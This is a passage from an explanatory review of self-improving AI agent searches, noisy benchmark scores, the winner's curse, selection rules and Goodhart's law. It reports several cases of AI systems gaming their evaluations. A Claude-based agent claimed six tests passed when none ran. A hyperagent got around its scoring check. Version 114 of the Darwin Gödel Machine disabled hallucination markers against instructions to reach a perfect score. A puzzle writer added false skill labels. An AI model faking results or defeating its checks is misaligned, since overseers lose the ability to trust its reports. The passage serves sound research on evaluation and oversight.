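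To choose a parent, the program draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that the pooled results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so the program sometimes picks it. After each test, the program decides whether to run another test or create a new agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead runs a whole batch of tests on each new child, even if the child fails the first nine. With the settings used in the experiments, the archive grows to about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

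The pooled value predicted descendants' success better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues calculated these after removing results that would have made the comparison circular. The correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is smaller, with correlations of 0.51 against 0.41.

With 800 tests for each method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computer time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385, though some of the saving comes from running more steps in parallel.

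Wang and colleagues also claim that the system designs coding agents at a human level. They ran a longer search and tested its best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the first agent. A leading human-designed scaffold with the same model solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the best agent.

Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but gave the agents more evidence for each change. Earlier systems usually based a change on the log of one failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's logs on two tasks to find a recurring weakness, or show a failing agent how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, so that it can adapt the idea to its own code. The family tree places the child under the agent whose code changed, so an overseer tracing where an idea came from also needs a record of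 which logs were used for each change.

### Changing the part that makes the changes

Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at rewriting itself, but getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't help in this way. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, built hyperagents to address this. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

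The experiments covered three main tasks: coding on Polyglot, predicting conferences' decisions on papers, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules that reinforcement learning uses, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the reward functions by how well the robot walked. In the final test, the agent instead had to write a function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median final-test scores over five runs, except for the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding score, which comes from the earlier paper.

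| Task | First hyperagent | Best hyperagent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 | not applicable |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.0 | 0.590 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.0 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgment improved. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right, so the improvement in judgment is closer to 20 points than 70. In coding, the Darwin Gödel Machine started from a stronger agent, which scored 0.142, so the two systems' gains were similar. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant on either of the other tasks, but they saved the work of adapting the system to each new task.

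Both the archive and the editable meta agent mattered. When the first meta agent made every change, the median score was 0.0 in paper review and 0.213 in robot reward design. Without an archive, the scores were 0.0 and 0.116.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot reward design, froze their meta agents, and had them improve agents that grade Olympiad mathematics solutions. After 50 iterations the median score had risen from 0.0 to 0.630, whereas the original meta agent produced no gain. Transferring only the meta agent gave nearly the same benefit (0.620), while transferring only the task agent gave little (0.100). The evolved meta agents had gained code for tracking scores across versions and a memory of what had worked, which included the notes on versions 55 and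 64.

Earlier experience seems to help hyperagents improve sooner more than it raises the score they eventually reach. In longer runs of 200 iterations, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The score of zero was again partly due to formatting failures, so some of the 0.630 gain came from learning to produce readable answers.

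The language model also limits what a better scaffold can do. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) used one unchanged model both to play text-based games and to rewrite its scaffold. A second layer rewrote the strategy for making those changes, and the code that ran this layer was fixed. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult sets of games, but did not improve on NLE, a version of the much harder game NetHack. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play, so the gains might be smaller for a model that reasons before each move. Zhou also cites an evaluation in which evolved scaffolds sometimes did no better than using more computation on each task, and overfitted badly.

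### Changing the evaluation

All of these searches score agents by a fixed standard, which stops being useful when every candidate scores about the same. Some tasks, such as writing a good paper, also have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets AI evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too.

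If the standard could change at any time, a rising score would mean little. The system therefore divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. Freeze one evaluator, which scores all the agents during the epoch.
2. Meanwhile, evolve rival evaluators and test them on examples with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the evaluator only if a rival does better on those examples.
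4. Delete the scores that the old evaluator gave, and rescore old agents when the search returns to them.

In a control experiment that skipped step 4, the ranking of agents hardly changed, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. But rescoring takes many tests, so the epochs get longer as the run proceeds. If each epoch ends after twice as many tests as the last, rescoring takes at most twice as many tests as the whole search.

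The known answers also limit how much a bad replacement can cost. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true accuracy on the full set of examples, and suppose each estimate of it is off by at most $\eta$. If the rival with the highest estimate wins, then

$$Q_{\text{new}} \geq Q_{\text{old}} - 2\eta$$

If the estimates are accurate to within three percentage points, the new evaluator can be at most six points worse than the old one. This guarantee applies only to the kind of judgment the examples test, and small losses could add up over several replacements.

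#### Results with and without a reliable test

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software tasks with automatic tests. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of scores. On tasks kept out of the search, the best agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed standard and 68.8% for the model in a basic scaffold. At high effort, the model in the basic scaffold passed 83.0%, so the evolved scaffold nearly made up for the lower effort.

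The evidence is weaker where no reliable test exists. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those from a fixed-standard search. When both searches used equal resources, the evolved writer's acceptance rate was 38.8%. All four reviewers, including three from other systems, preferred the evolved writers, but no human read the papers. AI reviewers can share a bias, and one of the four accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

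To reduce that bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds of paper, accepting 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones, but it still misjudged many good papers. Its verdicts matched 80% of the conferences' decisions, yet the conferences had accepted half of the human papers, so it must have rejected more than a third of the ones they accepted.

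In proof writing, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. That gap is well within the margin of error, and it disappears without the scores from the team's own grader. The human-designed system also produced more complete proofs.

The agents and evaluators in this system share code. On DeepSWE, 83% of accepted code changes affected code used by both the coder and its reviewer. The search is efficient because one change can improve both, but a flaw in the shared code could also affect both. The human-labelled examples offer some protection if they include cases that expose the flaw.

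### What people still control

These systems give agents progressively more to change, but people still set the limits of each search.

| System | What the agents can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Language models, benchmark, the step that proposes changes, rules for the archive and choice of parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Language models, benchmark, rules for testing and choosing agents |
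| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Language model, tasks, evaluator, number of iterations and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task agents, meta agent and AI evaluators | Examples with known answers, rules for replacing evaluators, the program that runs the search and records scores |

Some of these limits are temporary. In a side experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Their rules beat random choice but did not match the human-written rule, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. Iacob and colleagues want to add goals beyond the known answers because those answers now limit what their evaluators can learn. They would keep the answers as a guardrail.

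The agents in the first three systems ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can affect. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had time limits, and its developers monitored the code changes. Hyperagents had no general internet access and could not see the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues also published its logs of prompts, tool use, code changes and failures. For the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues report that they submitted none of the generated papers to a conference or journal.

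A sandbox contains accidents during the search, but it does not make the selected agent safe to release. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, selection could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive versions. They found no harmful behaviour in their main runs, but in a side experiment one version got around the check used to score it.

One advantage of scaffold changes over weight changes for oversight is that a person can read them. If an archive stores each code change, a reviewer can trace a tool or instruction back to the version that introduced it. This is feasible for 80 versions, but *Hyperagents* predicts that such systems could come to change faster than people can audit them. The archive also needs to include which language model was used, because the same scaffold can perform very differently with another one.

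## Choosing when scores are noisy

In the invented example, the shop kept C2, which scored 77, and F2, which scored 76, each on 200 enquiries. On 200 other enquiries either score could easily have come out three points higher or lower, because some batches of customers are easier to satisfy and a language model doesn't always give the same answer. Every score is therefore a measurement with an error in it:

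$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

True quality here means the average score a version would get if the developer could repeat the test endlessly. Noise is as likely to raise the score of a randomly picked version as to lower it. But the version with the highest of many scores is usually both good and lucky, so its true quality is usually lower than its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

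### How much of the winner's lead is real

Two numbers determine the size of the effect. One is how far the top score stands above the average, which depends on how many versions compete. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected lead is:

| Versions tested | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top score, in standard deviations | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The other is the share of that lead that is real:

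$$\text{real share} = \frac{\text{var(true)}}{\text{var(true)} + \text{var(error)}}$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that this is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will show.

Suppose a developer has 100 versions whose true success rates average about 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a test of 50 tasks, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 6.9 points (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 50). Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the top version scores about 19 points above average. True differences account for only 9/57 of the variance in scores, so only about 16% of that lead is real. The winner scores about 59%, but its true success rate is about 43%. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the error falls to 2.2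 points, and the winner scores about 9 points above average, of which about 6 are real.

The next table shows three ways to spend 50,000 task attempts on versions like these.

| Versions | Tasks for each | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 24.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 500 | 9.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |

The developer who tests 1,000 versions reports the best score and ends up with the worst version.

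These figures treat every attempt as independent. If all the versions do the same tasks, a hard task lowers every score alike, so comparisons between versions are somewhat more reliable than the table suggests.

Testing one change at a time doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the error. About one such change in six will still score better than the current version. If the standard deviation is 2 points, those changes will look about 1 point better on average, although each makes the system 2 points worse. A search that accepts every apparent improvement can therefore appear to make steady progress while its versions get worse.

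### How noisy agent scores are

Agents are especially hard to score because their tasks take many steps, and a small early difference can change everything after it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. They did each run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

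Half of these runs used temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the likeliest next word or word fragment. Their scores varied just as much as those of the other runs. The setting removes all randomness in theory, but rounding and the way the hardware groups its calculations can still change the result when two options are almost equally likely. In one example, two runs on the same task produced the same first 93 word fragments, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

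A standard formula gives the number of runs of each agent needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when single runs have standard deviation $s$:

$$n \approx 15.7 \, \frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

At the median of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36.

Luck does more damage when it affects what an agent does next. Some agents write notes after each task and reread them before later ones. The notes become part of the prompt, so each new note creates a new version of the agent. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two such methods on three sets of web-browsing tasks, with three runs of each. Adding notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. In one group of 48 tasks, the best and worst runs were 10 points apart.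 Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, so the overall increase is more reliable than any single figure.

Some of the notes show how this happens. When a map website failed to load in time, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate occasionally happened to be close enough to pass. The agent then saved the trick as a lesson, and the earlier in a run it saved it, the more often it used the trick later.

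Task order also affected the results. In the usual order, which starts with easy tasks, one of the methods raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Giving the note-writing model clearer instructions, along with grading details and error messages, recovered about a third of the loss.

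### The Resolution Hypothesis

A search stops improving either because it no longer produces better versions or because it can't identify them. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that the second is usually the reason. They define resolution as the smallest true improvement that a test can reliably distinguish from noise. They studied seven methods for evolving prompts, notes and scaffolds, using six language models and more than 10 million model calls.

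They first checked that better versions exist. A model wrote 100 sets of instructions for an agent, called skills, and the agent tried each skill 16 times on ten new tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A randomly chosen skill solved 49.2% of attempts, and the best skill for each task solved an estimated 61.8%. Most of that gap is itself the winner's curse, since 100 equally good skills would have produced an estimate of 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences. (One skill also scored 8.3 points above average over all ten tasks, but with only 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 could get much of that lead by chance.)

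With a second set of 100 skills, Zeng and colleagues compared rules for choosing between two skills from only one attempt by each at a task. Choosing by the result picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. AI judges that read the full record of the attempt did so 45% to 49% of the time. This was a harsh test, because a single pass or fail gives very little information, and a real search adds up results over many tasks.

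The re-test of real searches is stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues re-tested every version from repeated runs of two of the methods, eight times each, on the same 18 tasks. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the searches, but in the re-test the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The error on their 53-task final test was about 4 points, which implies an error of about 7 points on 18 tasks, so luck can easily produce rises as large as those in the searches.

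The true quality of the results also varied between runs of the same method. All the runs started from the same version, but by the last round the standard deviation was 2 to 5 points. Published comparisons rarely allow for this variation. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the papers reported a measure of variation, and only six of the results were averages of several runs. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs of each method on the least noisy benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

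Large effects can be detected even when scores are noisy. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on up to 200 tasks is far too big to be luck, since chance alone would raise the top score among 80 equally good versions by about 9 percentage points. But selection that can detect only large effects will favour whatever produces them, which is often a flaw in the test.

For example, the version of SpreadsheetBench's grading program that Zeng and colleagues examined read every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell. An instruction to write plain values instead of formulas therefore raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight runs of one method with a small model found it. With the grader repaired, the instruction still added about 6 points because some formulas still failed. A 6-point gain is only two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection, and just 2 of 12 newly evolved versions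 kept this practice. Across the benchmarks with similar flaws, repairing the test cut the median gain of evolved versions from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Some large gains were legitimate. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the first agent kept only its last two steps in memory, and changing that one setting added 29 points.

The hypothesis is best supported where tests are noisiest. All the experiments on choosing between individual versions used Terminal-Bench, and none of the methods changed a model's weights. But stronger models may not solve the problem of noisy scores soon, because their scores became steadier mainly where they were close to full marks, leaving little to improve.

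### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A company can benefit from the winner's curse without running an automated search. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score similar to a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many versions there under anonymous labels and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. The paper's conference abstract says that the provider with 27 private versions made one model public, and that it ranked second.

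To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

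The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between versions and argues that a leaderboard should help companies find their best models. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

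Arena is right that the identical copies' scores were compatible, since they differed by 17 points and each had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a company that can choose between the two scores still gains by picking the higher one. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high until fresh votes came in. Arena's figure is lower because it assumes more votes.

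Even with fresh votes, a company with 27 tries keeps another advantage over a competitor with one, because it can choose the version that Arena's voters like best. This is a real lead, but only in pleasing those voters. Both sides also have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit on how many versions a company can test privately at once, for example three, and permanently publishing every score. Arena, formerly LMArena, did not adopt these rules. Its *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, lets all providers test several versions and marks a score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. Waiting for these votes deals with lucky scores, but some providers can still test more versions than others.

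### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the error by the square root of $k$ but takes $k$ times as much compute. Zeng and colleagues tried this with one method, averaging 16 attempts per task instead of using one. Over 16 searches, the average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version would sometimes get a lucky score of, say, 80%. No later version could beat that, so the search stalled within four rounds.

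Wang and Lu point out that, on a fixed budget, testing every version $k$ times cuts the number of search rounds by a factor of $k$, and that versions near the cut-off are the hardest to tell apart. If the gap between two versions halves, separating them takes about four times as many repeats. Wang and Lu instead estimate each version's chance of being among the best and weight it accordingly in the next update. This suits evolution strategies, which average over many copies, but not a developer who must choose a single version to release.

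Retesting only the best versions on new tasks takes fewer attempts than testing every version at length. Suppose the developer with 100 versions tests all of them on 50 tasks, then tests the top ten on 450 new tasks and chooses by the new scores. The winner's true score will be a little over 5 points above average, compared with 6 if all 100 versions did 500 tasks, and the number of attempts falls from 50,000 to 9,500. Successive halving and the staged tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine save effort in a similar way. In this example, the winner's second score is still about 2 points too high because it is the best of ten, so an unbiased estimate needs another test on new tasks.

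*PACE* (2026) adapts the amount of testing to each decision. It runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks, compares the results in pairs, and accepts the change only when the evidence is strong enough. Its statistical method allows the program to check after every pair without increasing the risk of a false acceptance, so an obvious improvement needs fewer pairs than a marginal one. But the guarantee covers each decision separately, so at a 5% risk per decision, a search that tries 100 useless changes may still accept about five.

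More detailed scores can also help. Zeng and colleagues measured how often an agent ran its checks in a way that let it see any errors. This measure had 13 to 57 times less variance than pass-or-fail scores. They recommend it only for diagnosis, because an agent that checks its work more carefully does not necessarily solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which calls scaffolds "harnesses", found that evolving scaffolds worked well in long games that give detailed feedback. Evolution beat a simple search with the same budget by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games.

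#### Held-out tests and their reuse

A held-out test is one that played no part in making or choosing the version it is applied to. It gives an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen version performs, though it doesn't improve the choice itself. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this matters even if nobody trains the model. If a researcher compares several prompts on one set of examples and reports the best score, the selection alone inflates that score. The drawback of a held-out test is that the developer can't use the tasks reserved for it to select a version.

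A test stops being held-out once its results influence a choice. Suppose a team has a final test of 500 tasks, and its versions solve about 40% of them. If the team runs 20 equally good versions on the test and keeps the best, that version will look about 4 points better than it is. The same happens if the team tests the 20 versions one at a time, changing something after each disappointing score, and keeps the best. Limiting how often the test is used helps, as does logging every use, including the failures. New tasks are safer still, but someone has to write and check them.

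Even a held-out test shares the flaws of the benchmark it comes from. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work only on particular tasks from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. A held-out test exposes only the first kind. Zeng and colleagues found an example of the second in LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test. In 85 questions, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and the option that says this is always the right answer. Of those 85 questions, 46 are among the 106 in the final test. A version that chooses this option whenever it appears will get those 46 right without doing any mathematics.

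#### Correcting the score

A developer can also adjust the winner's score by multiplying its lead over the average by the share of score variance that comes from real differences between versions. In the 50-task example, this lowers the score from 59% to 43%. To estimate the share, the developer can test the same versions twice on different tasks and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The adjustment makes the reported score more accurate but doesn't identify the best version. In simulations, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that adjusting the winning score reduced its inflation, but models half a point apart remained hard to rank.

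### The safest-looking version

The same arithmetic applies when the score measures safety. Suppose ten versions give harmful answers to an average of 10% of a set of difficult prompts, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. On a test of 200 prompts, the standard error of each measured rate is about 2.1 points. The version that looks safest will have a measured rate of about 5.5%, but its true rate will be about 8%. If the company's limit is 6%, that version will pass the test even though its true rate is over the limit.

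Choosing between versions is even harder when failures are rare. A version that fails on average once in 100 prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. If a developer tests 100 such versions, about five will show no failures, but those five are no safer than the rest.

An overseer who sees only the chosen version's score can't tell how much of it is luck. They can roughly correct for luck if they also know the number of versions tested, the number of prompts and the spread of all the scores. A fresh test of the chosen version is better, as long as the developer doesn't keep submitting other versions to the same test until one passes.

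## Setting the selection criterion, and how versions exploit it

Retesting on new tasks makes a score more accurate, but a developer who selects versions by even a perfectly accurate score selects only for what it measures. The developer still has to decide what to measure and, if there are several measures, how to use them together to choose a version.

### Five rules applied to the same versions

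Suppose the shop in the invented example now has five versions of its assistant. Usefulness is the percentage of customers whose problem a version solves. Safety is the percentage of risky requests, such as a stranger asking for a customer's address, that it handles properly. Assume both figures are exact, so noise can be ignored.

| Version | Usefulness | Safety | Average | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
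| V1 | 90 | 70 | 80 | brief |
| V2 | 84 | 88 | 86 | brief |
| V3 | 78 | 96 | 87 | detailed |
| V4 | 74 | 94 | 84 | detailed |
| V5 | 60 | 90 | 75 | asks questions first |

Five common rules give five different results.

| Rule | Versions kept |
|---|---|
| Highest usefulness | V1 |
| Highest weighted sum, with equal weights | V3 |
| Safety of at least 85, then highest usefulness | V2 |
| Every version that no other beats on all measures | V1, V2, V3 |
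| Highest average within each style | V2, V3, V5 |

**One score.** Choosing by usefulness alone picks V1, which mishandles 30% of risky requests.

**A weighted sum** lets gains in usefulness offset losses in safety, at a rate set by the weights. With equal weights, one extra point of usefulness makes up for one lost point of safety. V3 scores highest when usefulness has less than 57% of the weight, V2 between 57% and 75%, and V1 above 75%. Few developers could explain why usefulness should get 50% of the weight rather than 60%, but that choice determines whether customers get V3 or V2.

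*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search at Google for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect attempts at cyber misuse. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic score determines which ones to build on. It tried about 2,500 designs, scoring each by a weighted sum of its errors on several datasets. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe, which was less than the selection score had suggested. The researchers believe much of the early progress was luck, because some random seeds happened to suit the chosen weights.

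**A threshold, then a ranking.** This rule rejects any version that scores below 85 on safety, however useful it is, and picks the most useful of the rest. Extra safety above 85 doesn't affect the choice, so the shop gets V2 rather than the safer V3. If more useful versions tend to be less safe, the winner will often be one that only just passes. Raising the threshold to 90 would make V3 the winner.

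**Keeping every unbeaten version** means dropping a version only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier. This rule needs no weights, and it keeps some versions that would not win a weighted sum under any choice of weights. For example, it would keep a version with 86 for usefulness and 80 for safety.

*GEPA* (2025), a method for evolving prompts, uses a stricter form of the rule and treats every training task as a separate measure. It keeps the candidates with the top score on at least one task, removes those that another candidate beats overall, and picks parents more often from those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that handles one difficult kind of task well can therefore survive with a poor average. However, selection pressure falls quickly as measures are added. If 100 versions have scores that are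 unrelated across measures, about 5 survive with two measures, 14 with three and 44 with five.

A developer can keep **the best of each kind**, an approach researchers call quality-diversity. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the developer divides the possible versions into cells by their features, such as style. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, the program picks a version from the archive, changes it, assigns the new version to a cell, and scores it. The new version enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it beats the version already there. V5 stays in the shop's archive because no other version asks questions first, and a later change might make that behavior an advantage. A shop that wants to release a single version still needs one of the other rules to choose it.

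Sorting versions by kind also gives them something new to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. One concerns ACES, a program that builds an archive of programming puzzles and sorts them into cells by the combination of skills they require. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the writing model started adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the labelling model repeated them. Most of the cells filled up, but largely with simple code under false labels. The developers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code.

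### Goodhart's law

The ACES archive illustrates Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. For selection, the law can be stated more precisely, and the result depends on how the measure relates to the property it is meant to track.

#### How far an unmeasured trait moves

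Let $M$ be the score used for selection and $T$ a trait that nobody measures, such as honesty. Express both in standard deviations from the population's average, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Then

$$T = \rho M + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Z$$

where $Z$ is the part of the trait that has nothing to do with the score. Picking the top scorer among $n$ versions raises $M$ by the expected maximum $m_n$, the lead of the top score given in the previous section, and does not affect $Z$. On average, therefore, the winner's trait is

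$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = \rho \, m_n$$

| Correlation with the score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.77 | +1.25 | +1.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

A developer would have to measure honesty in about 190 versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2 between honesty and the selection score. But even a correlation this weak can have a large effect on the version selected. If the least honest 5% of versions are unacceptable, the highest-scoring of 1,000 has about a 15% chance of being unacceptable, three times that of a version picked at random.

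With zero correlation, selection does no harm on average, but it doesn't remove bad versions. If 5% of versions have a hidden fault that does not affect the score, the winner has a 5% chance of having it, whether the developer chose from ten versions or ten thousand. Rejecting many candidates is therefore no evidence that the winner is free of the fault.

Repeated rounds add to both effects. If the developer picks the best of 10 five times in a row, each time making new versions from the last winner, the trait can move by 5 × −0.31, or about −1.5 standard deviations. This assumes that new versions inherit the parent's traits and vary as much as before. The five rounds use only 50 versions but move the trait more than twice as far as picking the best of 1,000 once. Selection doesn't make a fault unrelated to the score more likely to appear in a parent, but once one does, every descendant may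 inherit it.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays the same among the highest scorers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation in a reference population does not show that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal, because selection can reach versions for which the correlation no longer holds. It adds that proxies do not always become harmful and that stronger selection does not always worsen the result.

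#### When stronger selection makes the result worse

Suppose most versions score within a few points of each other, but one in 200 exploits a loophole that adds 30 points. With 10 versions, the chance that at least one exploits the loophole is about 5%, so the top scorer is usually a version that doesn't. The chance rises to 39% with 100 versions and 99% with 1,000, so a developer who picks the top scorer from 1,000 versions will almost always select one that exploits the loophole.

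Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the general case. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as the developer demands higher proxy scores. In the case they call benign, goal and error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the proxy. Among the very top scorers, the proxy becomes almost useless for telling good versions from better ones, but choosing a top scorer is still a good idea.

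The outcome changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. In the paper's example, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. The average goal among versions scoring above $m$ then falls in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the required score cuts this average to a quarter. Earlier work found a milder result for errors unrelated to the goal, in which the goal stops short of its best value.

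Experiments with language models have found a similar decline. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that as an agent is trained harder against a learned model of human preferences, its true performance rises, peaks and then falls, while its score from the learned model keeps rising. The study measured "true" performance with a separate, fixed model that stood in for human judges.

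A developer rarely knows in advance how heavy the error's tail is. In searches over code, though, heavy tails are likely, because exploiting a loophole in the scoring program can raise the score more than any real improvement.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

Zhang and colleagues found such a loophole when they used their Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a kind of hallucination. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

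The search lasted 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. The developers thought three tasks were enough because an agent that hallucinated on one would probably hallucinate on others. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no hallucinations. If it earned that point, it could earn a second by using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

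To detect hallucinations, the agent's program added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text written by the model, the model had imitated a tool call. The agents could not see the checking code while modifying themselves, but they were instructed not to change the markers.

Version 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved tool-use logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged that Version 96 reduced the problem somewhat without cheating.

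Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a different record format, against the instructions. The model then had no markers to copy into its text, so the check found no hallucinations, although the model could still invent tool calls.

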